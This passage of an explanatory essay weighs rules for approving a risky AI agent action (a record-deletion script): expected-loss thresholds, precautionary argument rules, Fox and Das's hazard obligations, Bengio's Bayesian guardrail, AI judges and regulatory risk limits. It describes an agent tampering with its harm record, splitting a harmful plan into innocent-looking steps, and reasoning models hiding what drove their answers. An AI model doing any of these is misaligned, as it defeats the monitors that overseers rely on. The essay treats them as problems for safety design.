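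The manager still has to choose which probability to compare with the limit. The agent's 300 clean runs give an estimate of 0.33% for serious loss and an upper bound of 1%. Both are above the 0.25% limit, so a manager who can't rely on the backup should refuse. The estimate would fall below the limit after 400 clean runs, and the upper bound after about 1,200. A manager who wants the best average result would use the estimate, while one who worries that the clean record was luck would use the bound. Between 400 and 1,200 clean runs, the first manager would permit the agent to run and the second would refuse.

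The limit also depends heavily on the size of the loss. The benefit in this table is always $500.

| Loss | Highest acceptable chance | Clean runs needed, using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.4% | About 120 |
| $200,000 | 0.25% | About 1,200 |
| $2 million | 0.025% | About 12,000 |
| $200 million | 0.00025% | About 1.2 million |

If the loss were only $20,000, the agent's existing record would be good enough. An assessor who leaves out lawsuits and departing customers could easily understate the loss by a factor of ten, which distorts the decision as much as understating the probability by the same factor.

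The rule breaks down if the loss is infinite, as some people think human extinction would be. The acceptable chance then falls to zero, and a manager must refuse any action that has even a remote chance of causing that loss. But refusing might also have a remote chance of causing it, for example if the action would have prevented another disaster. Both options then have an average result of minus infinity, so the rule cannot rank them. The manager can avoid this problem by giving the loss a very large but finite value, or by setting a fixed limit on its probability, whatever the benefit.

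### Who has to prove what

A manager who has only arguments could follow a precautionary rule and refuse an action while any argument that it could cause serious harm is unanswered. The manager could instead follow a permissive rule and approve the action unless somebody proves that it will cause serious harm. In the deletion example, nobody has answered the argument that the script might mistake a customer's only record for a duplicate, so under the precautionary rule the manager refuses. Nobody has proved that the script makes this mistake either, so under the permissive rule the manager approves. The two rules lead to different decisions on the same arguments because they place the burden of proof differently.

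*Determining Error Bounds for Hypothesis Tests in Risk Assessment* (McBurney and Parsons, 2001) discusses the same choice in statistics. A test can flag something harmless (a Type I error) or miss a real danger (a Type II error). With a fixed amount of data, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose a company tests each agent for 300 runs, and some agents cause a serious loss in 0.1% of runs and others in 1%.

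| Rule for approving an agent | Refuses a 0.1% agent | Approves a 1% agent |
|---|---|---|
| No run caused a loss | 26% of the time | 5% of the time |
| At most one run caused a loss | 4% of the time | 20% of the time |

Scientists usually limit the rate of false alarms to 5% or 1% and accept whatever rate of missed dangers results. Here, that would mean choosing the looser rule. McBurney and Parsons think this approach is reasonable for scientific publications, because false discoveries mislead other researchers. Supporters of the precautionary principle want regulators to limit missed dangers first, and the most extreme supporters would ban every new technology until someone proves it safe.

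McBurney and Parsons reject both as fixed rules because the consequences of each error differ from case to case. For instance, banning a chemical can itself harm people's health. In the deletion example, using a 1% agent loses the company about $1,500 per deletion on average, while refusing a 0.1% agent gives up about $300. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, the stricter rule costs about a fifth as much as the looser one. If a loss cost only $20,000, even the 1% agent would be worth using.

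They also use a version of the scale of labels that Fox described, with "accepted" as its highest grade. In their invented debate, one speaker argues that a chemical causes cancer in humans because it does so in rats. Nobody has objected yet, so the claim is "probable". Another speaker replies that the human body makes the chemical naturally, and that such chemicals don't cause cancer. This reduces the claim to "plausible". Someone then points out that rats also make it naturally, yet they got cancer. The claim is now "accepted", because its supporters have answered every attack.

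A company that gave permission whenever a safety claim was "probable" would reward developers for avoiding critics. Requiring the label "accepted" is better, provided somebody has seriously tried to attack the claim. McBurney and Parsons also studied when to stop arguing. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an "accepted" claim has at least a 90% chance of keeping its label permanently if the chance of new information is below 10%. For a new AI model, the chance of new information is probably much higher than 10%.

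### Deciding the deletion request

Before anyone tests the backup, both the precautionary rule and the probability rule lead to refusal. The manager should therefore order the test restore and have the copy kept where the agent's account has no permission to delete it.

If the restore succeeds, the script might still match the wrong records, but the company could recover them. There is then no undefeated argument that running the script would cause an unrecoverable loss, so the agent may run it.

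The probability rule gives the same answer by a wide margin. Even if the agent causes serious damage in 1% of its runs, the backup would have to fail about one time in four for the chance of an unrecoverable loss to reach 0.25%. A backup that someone has just restored is very unlikely to fail that often, as long as the agent can't reach it.

The manager can also work out how much the test is worth. If the backup has a 50% chance of working, the test has a 50% chance of allowing a deletion worth $500, so it is worth about $250 for this request alone. An engineer could probably run the test for less, and the result would also help with later requests.

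### Where the rules disagree

Suppose the script identifies customers by a code, and in about one deletion in a million, two customers share the same code. The script will then delete a record it should have kept. The argument is sound and nothing defeats it, so a manager who follows the precautionary rule refuses. But the expected loss is 20 cents and the benefit is $500. The probability rule is clearly better here if "one in a million" was calculated from the number of possible codes rather than guessed. Reviewers could accept "too unlikely to matter" as a defeater, but that would be using a probability.

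The opposite problem occurs when a harm is common but nobody can explain it. Suppose that after an update, the agent damages data in six of 100 runs. The estimated chance of damage in the next run is 7/102, or about 7%, which is more than 25 times the limit. A reviewer who wants to know the cause before believing in the danger might still approve the next script.

McBurney and Parsons describe public health debates in which critics dismissed a suspected danger because no one knew of a mechanism, and an explanation came only long after the statistics. One prominent psychologist proposed that the same genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer. British officials at first assured the public that there was no link between BSE, a cattle disease, and the human brain disease CJD. It is a mistake to dismiss a danger just because its cause is unknown, but weighing arguments doesn't require this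 mistake, since six failures in 100 runs are a good reason to expect another even if no one can explain them.

Both kinds of rule can fail when an agent takes many small actions. If each of 1,000 deletions has a 0.2% chance of an unrecoverable loss, each is under the 0.25% limit, but the chance of at least one loss is 86%. A large company might accept that, because it would expect to gain $499,000 and lose $400,000. A company that a single $200,000 loss would bankrupt should instead set a limit for the whole series. If it accepts a 1% chance of ruin over 1,000 deletions, each deletion can have only about a one in 100,000 chance of an unrecoverable loss.

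Small actions can also be steps in one harmful plan. An agent might copy a password, open a connection and send a file, none of which looks serious alone. Safety engineers call it "salami slicing" when someone divides a danger into pieces and shows that each piece is acceptable. *Shield synthesis* describes a program that removes any action from the list of available actions if the system and its surroundings could force a breach of the safety rules afterwards. This catches harmless-looking steps that lead to trouble later, but only if the developer has an accurate model of what each action can lead to.

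### Fox and Das: an obligation for every hazard

John Fox and Subrata Das described a design for AI agents in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). Fox explains in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001) that they were building software for cancer care and chose formal logic because it could provide some guarantees of quality. Cancer drugs are often toxic, and *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994) treats every decision about them as critical to safety.

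Their agent forms beliefs, goes on to commit to an option, and then plans how to carry it out, as Fox recounts in *The CREDO stack*. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool later set out much the same sequence from belief to commitment. In *Delivering clinical decision support services*, Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2010) say that such commitments should depend on safety criteria as well as on which option has the best arguments. A treatment with many points in its favour could therefore still be rejected on safety grounds.

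Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, turn this approach into a procedure for developers. A team first searches systematically for hazards. Each hazard creates an obligation that the designers must meet, and they must show by testing that they have done so. The team writes up the hazards, the design choices and the supporting arguments as a safety case. While the software runs, a "guardian" function can monitor for unusual events and intervene if an action looks wrong or nobody has responded to a hazard.

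For the deletion request, the hazard is the permanent loss of customer records. The obligation would be to keep a copy that the agent can't reach and that someone has successfully restored. A guardian would block the deletion without such a copy. This requires no probability estimate, although Fox and Thomson want the effort to match the risk, which they grade in four levels by the kind of harm the software could cause.

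In MIRI's 2014 interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox admitted that commercial developers had not adopted active safety management as he had hoped. He had expected them to accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, an expectation he later called naive. He also doubted that existing methods could guarantee the safety of a general AI system, because it would meet hazards its designers had not anticipated.

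### Bengio's proposal: a bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action when the chance of harm might be too high. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee of wise people with different theories about the world, one of whom is right. If nobody knows which one, the committee must adopt its members' highest estimate of the danger to be sure of not underestimating it. The guardrail does the same with theories in a computer, but leaves out those that the evidence has made very implausible.

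The invented figures below apply this to the deletion script.

| Theory | Probability after seeing the data | Chance of loss if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The script matches records correctly | 90% | 0.01% |
| It sometimes confuses similar addresses | 9% | 0.1% |
| It treats customers with the same name as duplicates | 1% | 10% |

The average chance of loss, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 0.12%. That is below the limit of 0.25%, so a manager using the average would approve the script. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If α is 0.5%, all three theories stay, the highest chance of loss is 10%, and the guardrail blocks the script. If α is 5%, the theory about names drops out, the highest chance of loss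 is 0.1%, and the script may run.

The guarantee depends on δ, the acceptable chance that the method fails. If α is less than δ multiplied by the true theory's probability before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is never below the true chance of harm. If δ is 5% and the true theory started at 1%, for example, α must be below 0.05%. But nobody knows which theory is true, so its starting probability is unknown.

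This rule is similar to the precautionary one, but it uses numbers. It forbids an action as long as a credible theory predicts harm, even if the average risk is low.

The proof assumes that the true theory is one of those the system considers. The developer must also supply data about what counts as harm, and the computer must be able to work out how probable each theory is. A simpler version of the method also assumes that all observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source, an assumption Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic.

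The guardrail was tested in a small simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that killed the agent. When α was very low, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was high, the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average risk. Even a guardrail given the true risks let the agent die often when it permitted actions with a 10% chance of harm, because 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

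An agent might also interfere with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes a report of harm" fit the data equally well. A system that learned only the second would not classify deleting the report as harmful. Keeping both theories helps if the system also counts tampering as a harm.

Bengio launched a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for agents. The 2024 paper lists the main problems such a project has to solve: the calculations are too large to do exactly, a neural network that approximates them will make errors, and an agent could learn to exploit those errors.

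### When an AI model is the judge

Companies already use AI models to judge what other models may do. Anthropic's automated check for coding commands, for example, blocks 89% of clearly dangerous ones. If it caught the same share of harmful deletion scripts and passed nearly all harmless ones, a pass would lower the estimated chance of serious loss from 0.33% to about 0.04%, which is low enough for the manager to approve the deletion. But the 89% rate is for clearly dangerous commands, and a subtle error in matching records is not clearly dangerous. If the check caught only 20% of such errors, a pass would lower the estimate only to 0.27%, and the manager should still refuse.

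A judge that gives probabilities also needs to be calibrated. Barrett and colleagues' panel of models in 2025 and the best model on ForecastBench in 2026 had encouraging forecasting results, but good calibration on public questions may not carry over to a company's private database. The company should compare the judge's probabilities with the outcomes of its own scripts. Because serious losses are rare, it could also plant harmful scripts in a test system and check how likely the judge thinks they are to cause damage.

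The judge's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

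This is a serious weakness if a reviewer reads the reasons to decide whether to trust the judge, but it matters less if the reviewer treats them as claims to check. "Nobody has ever restored this backup" is true or false regardless of why the model wrote it, and if true, it is useful to the manager.

Several designs for AI systems in medicine and driving don't rely on a model's judgement alone. In *CoSafe*, a language model assesses road hazards, but seven fixed rules can override it, for example by triggering emergency braking when an object is too close and getting closer. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes agents that cannot change a patient's care without a clinician's digital signature. The software that controls the agents' tools enforces this requirement, so an agent's reasoning can't bypass it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*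 recommends verifying important facts before an agent acts, and sending cases to a person when results are missing or contradictory.

*Safety-constrained and runtime-assured LLM multi-agent decision making for intelligent vehicle systems* tests such an arrangement by removing parts of the system one at a time. The clearest benefits came from a validator that applied fixed rules and from a simple local backup for when the model failed. The evidence did not support a similar benefit from the risk-assessment step. The test covered only one system in a limited set of driving scenarios, but a database could also apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting any deletion unless its log shows a recent successful restore.

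### Numerical limits, and who should set them

Fixed limits on risk are common in other dangerous industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive puts the highest tolerable yearly chance of death at one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards anything below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that Fox and Thomson also adopt for medical software.

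Under such limits, whether the risk from AI is tolerable depends on whose estimate is used. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 20,000 per year. The AI experts put it at 3%, or about one in 2,600 per year. By the British standard for the public, the experts' figure is intolerable, while the superforecasters' falls in the range where the operator must reduce the risk as far as practicable. These estimates cover all AI, not one model, and a limit designed for individual deaths is arguably too lenient for an event that would kill everyone.

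*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that companies define how much risk is acceptable and use that to decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Companies would base day-to-day decisions mainly on these capability limits, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The approach is practical, but experts must still judge how a capability relates to risk, and an error in that judgement would affect every later decision that relies on it.

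The break-even formula shows why developers should not set the limits alone. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a model that could cause $1 billion in damage. Under the formula, it can release the model if the chance of disaster is below 9%. If the developer expects to pay for only $50 million of the damage, its limit rises to 67%. The people who would bear the rest of the damage have no share in the $100 million and would presumably choose a much lower limit.

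Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds. McBurney and Parsons regard regulatory decisions as political in the end, because somebody has to balance the interests of different groups. The EU's Code of Practice currently leaves developers to define their own levels of acceptable risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do.

A regulator that sets a numerical risk limit must also decide what counts as meeting it. In the deletion example, 400 clean runs are enough if the developer may use its best estimate, but it needs 1,200 if it must use the upper bound. A new model has no record of runs, so the regulator would also need a standard for judging the supporting argument.
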